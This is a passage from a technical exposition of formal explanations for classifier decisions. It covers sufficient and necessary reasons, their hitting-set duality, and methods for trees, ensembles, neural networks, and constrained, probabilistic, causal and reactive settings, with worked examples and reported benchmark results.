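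The 42-year-old with a BMI of 28 is an example. The tree first tests age, then compares BMI with 30, 27 or 25, depending on the age group.

| Age branch | Formula for the branch | After adding the instance's age |
|---|---|---|
| under 18 | false | 40 or over |
| 18 to 39 | BMI from 27 to 30 | BMI from 27 to 30, or 40 or over |
| 40 or over | BMI from 27 to 30 | BMI from 27 to 30 |

The first formula is false because someone under 18 with a BMI of 28 would get a no. Joining the entries in the last column with "and" gives "aged 40 or over, with a BMI from 27 to 30", the same complete reason as before.

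The rules handle each connection in the graph once, so the running time and the size of the formula grow linearly with the size of the graph. Similar methods work for sentential decision diagrams, a kind of logical circuit that can be much smaller than a decision graph. Darwiche and Ji credit Darwiche and Hirth with an earlier linear-time method for another kind of circuit, but that method needs a separate circuit for each class.

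The resulting formula has the property that the length calculation needed, namely that the branches of each "or" share no features. Darwiche and Ji use this to list all the shortest necessary reasons in three passes. The first pass calculates the length of every part. The second goes through each "and" and removes any part that is longer than the whole "and". The third builds lists of sets, starting with the smallest parts:

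- A single characteristic gives one set, containing only itself.
- For "A or B", we combine each set from A with each set from B.
- For "A and B", we pool the two lists.

For example, suppose the complete reason is

(a or b) and (c or (d and (e or f)))

The length of "d and (e or f)" is 1, so the second pass removes "(e or f)", which has length 2. This leaves "(a or b) and (c or d)", and the third pass returns {a, b} and {c, d}. The decision's only other necessary reason, {c, e, f}, is longer, and the program never has to build it.

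Listing necessary reasons normally requires comparing the sets to discard any that contain another, but this algorithm can skip that step. After the second pass, all the sets it pools at an "and" have the same length, so none can properly contain another. At an "or", the branches share no features, so the combined sets cannot contain each other either.

The running time is at most proportional to M × E, where M is the number of shortest reasons and E is the number of connections in the formula. Combining or pooling lists never makes them shorter, so no intermediate list is longer than the final one, and the program handles at most M sets at each connection.

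Darwiche and Ji tested the methods on ten decision trees and five decision graphs, with a limit of 60 seconds per instance. The table shows average times for four of them, and the number of instances that ran out of time. Each row covers 1,000 instances.

| Classifier | Nodes | Shortest necessary reasons | All necessary reasons | All sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree for images of clothing | 6,681 | 0.0008 s | 0.012 s | 3.8 s, 657 unfinished |
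| Tree for handwritten digits | 4,365 | 0.0008 s | 0.010 s | 4.6 s, 622 unfinished |
| Graph "mooring" | 14,468 | 0.019 s | 0.77 s, 1 unfinished | 2.4 s, 14 unfinished |
| Graph "math-skills" | 3,693,629 | 0.029 s | 0.43 s, 18 unfinished | 0.29 s, 26 unfinished |

The averages leave out instances that ran out of time, so the times in the last two columns are too low wherever this happened. The search for shortest necessary reasons always finished, even on a graph with 3.7 million nodes.

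That graph has only 46 yes/no features, though. Computation that takes time linear in the graph's size is still slow if the graph is enormous, and the times in the table exclude building the graph from the original classifier.

### Forests and boosted trees

Random forests and boosted classifiers such as XGBoost combine the outputs of many trees. Changing one tree's output may not change the overall decision, so we can no longer read the necessary reasons off individual leaves, and programs use solvers to find them instead.

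In November 2026, *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* reported tests on 3,755 XGBoost decisions. Finding one sufficient reason took 1.5 seconds on average and 0.27 seconds at the median. The necessary reasons that the program found had two features on average, and at least half had only one. No search for either kind of reason reached the five-minute limit. A method that enumerated instances exceeded the same limit on 428 of the decisions. The times exclude translating each classifier into constraints, which is done once.

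These figures are for finding a single reason. Finding every reason can take much longer, as it did in the 2020 experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) lists contrastive explanations for random forests by encoding the problem as logical rules for a solver. Its averages for complete lists cover only the instances where the solver finished, so they may understate how many explanations the harder instances have.

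### Neural networks

For neural networks, a program called a verifier replaces the solver. For each query, it fixes some of the inputs and checks whether changing the others can alter the decision.

The deletion procedure needs only one such query per feature, but each query may be slow. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* considers a network that controls a robot for k steps. The direct method joins k copies of the network into one and verifies them together. Since verification is NP-complete, making the network k times larger could increase the time exponentially. The paper's method avoids much of this extra time by checking shorter sequences of steps where it can.

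Exact answers are most realistic for small networks, such as the one with 3,604 neurons in the earlier pixel tests. Larger networks can be handled if their designers train them to be easy to verify. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) produces explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons, all trained to withstand small changes to their inputs. Its method takes about an hour per image for networks with tens of millions of parameters, also trained for verification.

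Even then, the verifier cannot always settle a query. The paper therefore introduces a weaker kind of explanation that allows for features whose effect the verifier could not determine. An auditor must assume that the decision might not survive the changes in an unsettled query, so a list of safe sets from such a program may be incomplete.

Another way to make the problem manageable is to consider only small changes. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) finds contrastive explanations within a chosen distance of the original instance and applies its methods to images of handwritten digits and traffic signs. Any set of features it finds contains an ordinary necessary reason, because changing those features can alter the decision. But if it finds none, a larger change might still alter the decision.

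A network's design can also make verification easier. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs, so the worst change to one feature is the same whatever happens to the others, much as in a perceptron. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses this structure to find sufficient reasons with a number of verifier queries that grows logarithmically with the problem's size, and each query concerns one of the small networks. For ordinary networks, according to the paper, verification queries "do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models".

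## When some changes are impossible, linked or unlikely

Luna's necessary reasons are based on the assumption that an applicant could have any of the 32 combinations of feature values. In most real data, some combinations never occur because one feature limits another. A necessary reason may then depend on an instance that cannot exist, and a claim that the decision survives certain changes may fail only because of such an instance.

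Suppose a cinema's classifier approves ticket sales for an adult film to anyone aged 18 or over. It has two yes/no features, being an adult (a) and being a registered voter (v), and only adults can register to vote. Petra is both, so she gets a ticket.

| Adult | Voter | Decision | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | ticket | yes (Petra) |
| yes | no | ticket | yes |
| no | no | refusal | yes |
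| no | yes | refusal | no |

The ordinary definition gives one necessary reason, {a}. But changing a alone would make Petra a child who is registered to vote, which is impossible. The only possible person the cinema refuses differs from her on both features.

### Leaving out impossible instances

We can correct this by adding a constraint C to the definition of survival:

for all instances y that satisfy C: if y agrees with x on every feature outside S, then class(y) = class(x)

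A necessary reason is now a minimal set of characteristics whose change can alter the decision without violating C. Petra's only necessary reason is {a, v}. Her ticket survives changes to {a} only because no possible person differs from her on age alone, so this does not mean that the cinema ignores age.

Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, treat the classifier as undefined on impossible instances. They prove that the resulting sufficient reasons are those of an ordinary classifier that returns yes if the original does or if the instance is impossible. For Petra, this classifier's formula is "a or v", so her sufficient reasons are {a} and {v}. The reason {v} is sufficient because being a voter guarantees that she is an adult.

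The new classifier is an ordinary one, so existing algorithms work on it and the hitting-set duality still holds. The only minimal hitting set of {a} and {v} is {a, v}, which is correct. Counting impossible instances as refusals instead would bring back the original formula, "a", and the original problem.

Constraints affect the two kinds of reason in opposite ways. Gorji and Rubin prove that every ordinary sufficient reason has a constrained one that is at least as general. In one of their examples, a company invites a graduate who took courses in probability and artificial intelligence but not in logic. The ordinary sufficient reason contains all three facts, but the constrained one leaves out the probability course.

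Necessary reasons get longer or disappear when some changes are ruled out. Any possible change that alters the decision also counts under the ordinary definition, which allows every change, so every constrained necessary reason contains an ordinary one. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) reports that background knowledge substantially shortened sufficient reasons and lengthened contrastive ones. It describes the longer contrastive reasons as far more useful because they do not assume that every combination of feature values is possible.

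A set of features that is safe under the ordinary definition therefore stays safe under any constraint, and a decision's margin cannot shrink. This means that ignoring constraints can produce false alarms but not false assurances. Using constraints removes the false alarms, but the guarantee then depends on the constraints being true. Gorji and Rubin assume that excluded instances never appear in the data. If a clerk recorded Petra's age as 17 and left her voter registration unchanged, the cinema would refuse her, even though the constrained analysis classes {a} as safe.

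### Reasons that hold only because features are linked

Petra's second sufficient reason, {v}, is correct but odd, because the cinema never checks whether she is a voter. Cooper and Amgoud (2023), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints*, call such reasons superfluous. They argue that besides removing impossible instances, we should use the fact that some characteristics imply others.

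Their solution compares the reasons' coverage, which is the set of possible instances each reason applies to. The reason {a} applies to all adults, while {v} applies only to registered adults, so they keep {a} and discard {v}.

This can make a list much shorter. In a ten-feature version of one of their examples, the classifier returns yes exactly when feature 10 is present, and a constraint makes feature 10 present exactly when at least five of the other nine are. An instance with all ten features has 127 constrained sufficient reasons: feature 10 by itself, and each of the 126 sets of five other features. Coverage removes those 126 sets and leaves only feature 10.

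However, the shorter list no longer determines the necessary reasons. To change this decision without violating the constraint, feature 10 and five others must all change, so every constrained necessary reason has six features. The hitting sets of the shorter list give only {feature 10}. For Petra, they give {a}, but changing only a would again describe an impossible person. Coverage therefore helps to show what the classifier uses, but we need the full constrained list to find which features can safely change.

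Finding these explanations is also harder. Cooper and Amgoud show that using a sample of the possible instances makes the task much easier, but the explanations may then be inconsistent with each other.

A feature's value may also be unknown. In *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs*, Béjar, Morgado and colleagues (2023) let an unknown feature take any value. In their example, a decision tree assesses whether a patient has dengue fever when the patient's temperature and count of neutrophils, a kind of white blood cell, are unknown. The tree predicts that dengue is "likely" or "probable" whatever the missing values are. If we treat these two classes as one decision, its necessary reasons are {platelet count} and {hematocrit, white cell count}, where hematocrit is the share of red cells in the blood.

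The duality still holds, but the guarantee about changes is weaker. A different platelet count can alter the diagnosis only if the unknown neutrophil count also has a suitable value.

### Changes within a limit

If only small changes to numeric features matter, we can choose a distance d and a limit ε (epsilon), and define survival as follows:

for all instances y with d(x, y) ≤ ε: if y agrees with x on every feature outside S, then class(y) = class(x)

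The 42-year-old with a BMI of 28 gets a yes because people aged 40 or over need a BMI of at least 25. The minimum is 27 for people who are at least 18 but under 40, and 30 for those under 18. Suppose we count five years of age or two BMI points as one unit, and define the distance between two people as the larger of their two differences.

| Limit ε | Largest change to each feature | Necessary reasons within the limit |
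|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 years, 1 BMI point | none |
| 1 | 5 years, 2 BMI points | {age, BMI} |
| 2 | 10 years, 4 BMI points | {BMI} |
| 5 | 25 years, 10 BMI points | {age}, {BMI} |

With a limit of 1, changing the person's age to 39 and BMI to 26.5 gives a no, but neither change is enough by itself. With a limit of 2, the BMI alone can fall below 25. A larger limit allows more changes, so existing necessary reasons may shrink and new ones may appear. A set that is safe at one limit is safe at every smaller limit, but not necessarily at a larger one.

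*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) proves that the hitting-set duality holds within any such limit. It also shows that an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that the classifier puts in a different class, exists within the limit exactly when the decision has a necessary reason there. If there are no adversarial examples, as in the first row of the table, the decision survives every change within the limit and its only sufficient reason is the empty set. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* identifies this as a special case of the duality.

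This connection also helps with computation, because programs that test robustness can answer the deletion procedure's queries.

If distance is the number of features that change, a limit of k keeps the ordinary necessary reasons with k or fewer features. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes this link in terms of adversarial examples. For other distances, which sets of features are necessary reasons depends on the units. If one unit were ten BMI points instead of two, {BMI} would already be a necessary reason at a limit of 0.5.

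### Changes that probably matter

Under constraints and distance limits, an instance counts either fully or not at all. A probability distribution gives each instance a weight, so rare combinations count for less and impossible instances have probability zero.

Bassan and colleagues define two kinds of reason for the decision on an instance x, using a chosen probability δ (delta):

- S is a δ-sufficient reason if the decision stays the same with probability at least δ when we keep the features in S and draw the others at random.
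- S is a δ-contrastive reason if the decision changes with probability at least δ when we draw the features in S at random and keep the others.

The second condition is

Pr(class(y) ≠ class(x), given that y agrees with x on every feature outside S) ≥ δ

They state that δ = 1 gives back the ordinary definitions. This is true of sufficient reasons if every instance has some chance of occurring, but it is not true of contrastive explanations. A random draw can return the original values, which leave the decision unchanged, so the probability of a change is always below 1. An ordinary contrastive explanation only requires that probability to be above 0.

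For Luna, suppose the two values of each feature are equally likely and the features are independent.

| Features drawn at random | Combinations | Rejections | Probability of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| {r} | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| {e, g} | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| {f, g, w} | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| {f, r} | 4 | 1 | 25% |

The last row shows that a safe set can now have an unsafe subset, which is impossible under the ordinary definition. Letting f vary as well as r halves the probability of rejection, because Luna would still get in if she were a first-time applicant without a rich hometown. If we accept a 25% risk, {f, r} is safe but {r} is not.

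The deletion procedure relies on that property. It stops when it can't remove any single feature, but under the probabilistic definition, removing several at once might still work, so its result may not be minimal.

One way to restore the property is to measure errors as a share of all instances, instead of only those that match x on the fixed features. In *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021) call a set S acceptable if at most a share δ of all instances both match x on S and get a different decision from x. Fixing more features never increases this share. The duality holds again, and for decision trees the deletion procedure finds a minimal set in polynomial time.

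But the new measure can hide a serious risk. Only one of the 32 profiles is exactly like Luna's but without a rich hometown, and the classifier rejects it. That is an error of about 3%, so with a tolerance of 5% her other four characteristics count as sufficient for admission, even though the classifier is certain to reject her if only her hometown changes.

Izza and colleagues tested their method on decision trees. Precision in the table means the percentage of matching instances that received the same decision.

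| Dataset | Average size with no errors allowed | Average size with δ = 0.01 | Average precision with δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5.1 | 3.3 | 85.7% |
| allhyper | 4.4 | 3.0 | 98.4% |
| ann-thyroid | 3.9 | 1.4 | 96.9% |
| fars | 5.9 | 2.0 | 75.2% |
| kddcup | 11.4 | 4.4 | 53.7% |

The explanations were much shorter, but a 1% tolerance did not make them 99% reliable. On kddcup, almost half of the matching instances received a different decision on average. The paper's worked example confuses error among all instances with error among matching instances. It reduces an explanation from five yes/no features to two and concludes that the prediction holds for more than 97% of matching instances. The figures guarantee only about 89%, because the 2.7% error is a share of all instances and only a quarter of them match.

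### Averaging over all instances

Bassan and colleagues restore the property differently, by averaging the probability over all instances instead of calculating it for one. For a contrastive reason, we draw an instance at random, redraw the features in S, and measure how often the decision changes.

With the same distribution as before, redrawing r changes the decision of Luna's classifier 18.75% of the time on average, redrawing f changes it 12.5% of the time, and redrawing both changes it 25% of the time. Adding f to {r} therefore raises the average, although it lowers the probability for Luna.

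Bassan and colleagues prove that these averages never fall when S grows, for either kind of reason. The deletion procedure therefore works again. They prove two more properties for independent features:

- The average for contrastive reasons is submodular, meaning that a feature adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it. In the example, f adds 12.5 percentage points to the empty set but only 6.25 to {r}.
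- The average for sufficient reasons is supermodular, meaning that a feature adds at least as much to a larger set.

Submodularity makes a simple method work well for finding a short contrastive reason. The method starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that raises the average most. When the method is used to find sufficient reasons, its accuracy also depends on the curvature, which measures how much a feature's contribution varies with the features already chosen.

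The main theorems compare the averaged task with the same task for a single instance. "Hard" means NP-hard.

| Task | Averaged over instances | One instance |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient reason for a decision tree, independent features | polynomial time | hard |
| Minimal sufficient or contrastive reason for a neural network or tree ensemble, probabilities from a dataset | polynomial time | hard |
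| Nearly shortest contrastive reason for the same models | within a factor that grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size | hard to approximate within any bounded factor |
| Nearly shortest sufficient reason for the same models | within a factor that also depends on the curvature | hard to approximate within any bounded factor |

The averaged results in the last two rows assume independent features as well as probabilities from a dataset. Without a limit on size, the number of minimal averaged sufficient reasons can still grow like 2^n divided by the square root of n for some classifiers with n features, although there is only one such reason when δ = 1.

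Surprisingly, neural networks become manageable here, although even decision trees are hard for single instances. This is largely because the probabilities come from a dataset, so a program only needs to run the network on the dataset's rows instead of searching every possible input. But the result isn't guaranteed to hold for instances outside the dataset. If no other row shares Luna's exam result, application history, grades and work experience, {r} has a zero probability of changing her decision according to the data.

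A developer can use the averaged result to find features that rarely affect decisions, but Luna cannot use it to find out whether her own admission is safe.

### Interventions and causes

In the definitions so far, some features change and the others stay as they are, whereas an intervention in a causal model sets some variables and then recalculates everything that depends on them.

Suppose Petra's age determines whether she can register to vote. If we intervene to make her 17, she also loses her registration, so this single intervention is enough to make the cinema refuse her. Intervening on her registration doesn't change her age, so she still gets a ticket.

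This gives a shorter explanation than {a, v} without using an impossible person. But we need to know which feature affects which, and the constraint "only adults can register" does not contain this information. We also lose the guarantee that features outside the explanation stay the same.

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) applies interventions to crashes of a simulated self-driving car. The model has one yes/no variable for each obstacle on the track. Removing an obstacle leaves the others in place, but the simulation runs again from the start, so the car's later positions and speeds can all change. Editing one input to the car's neural network at one moment would miss these effects.

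They define two kinds of explanation for a crash:

- A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that causes the same crash when we remove all the others.
- A necessary explanation is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene prevents that crash.

In one scene, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing 1 and 3 together prevents it, so {1, 3} is a necessary explanation. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent it, but Yaacov and colleagues consider this uninteresting.

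The paper's necessary explanations are ordinary necessary reasons if we treat the simulation as a classifier that returns "same crash" or "different outcome". Its sufficient explanations are weaker than ordinary sufficient reasons, because they only have to produce the same crash on a track without the other obstacles. Suppose obstacle A causes a crash by itself, obstacle C steers the car clear of A, and obstacle B pushes it back toward A. With all three present, the car crashes. Then {A} is a sufficient explanation and {B} is a necessary one, but they share no obstacle, so the hitting-set duality fails. This fits the paper's statement that neither kind can be deduced from the other.

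A "different outcome" may also be another crash, since the definition requires only that the car no longer fail in the same way.

Finding a necessary explanation can take many simulations. To reduce the number, Yaacov and colleagues' program first tries 50 random removals and uses the results to rank the obstacles by responsibility. An obstacle's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it, or 0 if there is none. The program then removes obstacles in that order until the outcome changes, and puts back any that did not need to be removed.

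They tested it on 1,500 crashes across 15 track designs in two simulators, with 15 to 19 obstacles in each scene. The program could not remove the obstacle that the car hit. In every setting, it needed fewer simulations on average than an exhaustive search.

They also used necessary explanations to search for counterfactuals, which here are similar scenes where the car does not fail. Their program uses a third of its 400 simulations to find necessary explanations and the rest to move only the obstacles in those explanations. They compared it with random changes and with DeCaF, which learns to predict the car's behaviour from earlier simulations. The table gives averages for four designs with 19 obstacles.

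| Track | Simulations: exhaustive / ranked | Distance to counterfactual: necessary / DeCaF / random |
|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer, sinusoidal, short and narrow | 2,816 / 2,076 | 0.42 / 0.67 / 1.03 |
| LiteRacer, lane shift, long and wide | 402 / 161 | 0.30 / 0.38 / 0.71 |
| MetaDrive, curve | 340 / 324 | 0.19 / 0.21 / 0.36 |
| MetaDrive, mixed | 799 / 713 | 0.13 / 0.22 / 0.29 |

The ranking saved much less work in the MetaDrive simulator, where counterfactuals were also harder to find. In LiteRacer, random changes produced a counterfactual every time, so the advantage of necessary explanations there was smaller changes. The results support using necessary explanations to repair a failing scene, provided the simulator is accurate and behaves the same way each time.

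### Decisions over time

When a system makes a series of decisions, a change at one step may be possible only if earlier steps also change. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* includes the system's rules for moving between steps in its definition of a contrastive explanation. Suppose changing one input at step 2 would alter the network's action, but the rules require that input to have the same value at steps 1 and 2. The explanation must then include the input at step 1 as well. If no change to earlier steps could make the altered input possible, the paper calls the explanation spurious and discards it.

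The paper tested this on 931 sequences of moves by networks that steer an agent through a grid. Finding a smallest sufficient reason for each step separately, without the transition rules, gave an average of 35 features per sequence. Computing sufficient reasons from contrastive explanations that respected the rules reduced the average to seven, but took 39 seconds instead of four. This second method finished for 99.7% of the sequences.

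*Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) considers systems that run forever. In one example, a program controls two users' access to a shared resource and never gives user 2 access once user 1 has made a request. Both users request access at every step. User 1's first request is a sufficient reason why user 2 never gets access, and removing that request alone would change the outcome. But to prevent user 1 from ever getting access, we would have to remove all of user 1's requests, and there are infinitely many.

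Some outcomes in such systems have no minimal sufficient reason. One example is that user 1 gets access infinitely often. Any infinite set of user 1's requests guarantees this, but removing one request always leaves an infinite set that also guarantees it.

Frenkel and Rutman Moshe report that the duality between sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations fails in this setting. They prove only that every minimal contrastive explanation changes at least one event in each minimal sufficient reason. They attribute the failure to the system, which affects the outcome along with the property being explained. This account seems incomplete, because a fixed system of this kind returns one output sequence for each input sequence, much as a classifier returns one class for each instance. The grid experiment also used the duality successfully with transition rules over a limited number of steps.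 Infinite sequences are a more likely cause, because the minimal sets that the duality relates may not exist for them.

They solve this by giving a general property as the reason, such as "user 1 makes infinitely many requests". A weakest sufficient property always exists and is unique, but it describes every input sequence that leads to the outcome, so it is the same whichever sequence we are explaining. Darwiche raised the same objection to giving the whole admission formula as the reason for Luna's admission.

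Checking a sufficient reason or a minimal contrastive explanation for these systems is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a program can solve with polynomial memory. On small examples, a prototype checked each of seven proposed sufficient properties in about 0.4 seconds and found each of six weakest sufficient properties in about 13 milliseconds. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe wrote the systems into the tests by hand, so the times do not show how the method would perform on large systems.
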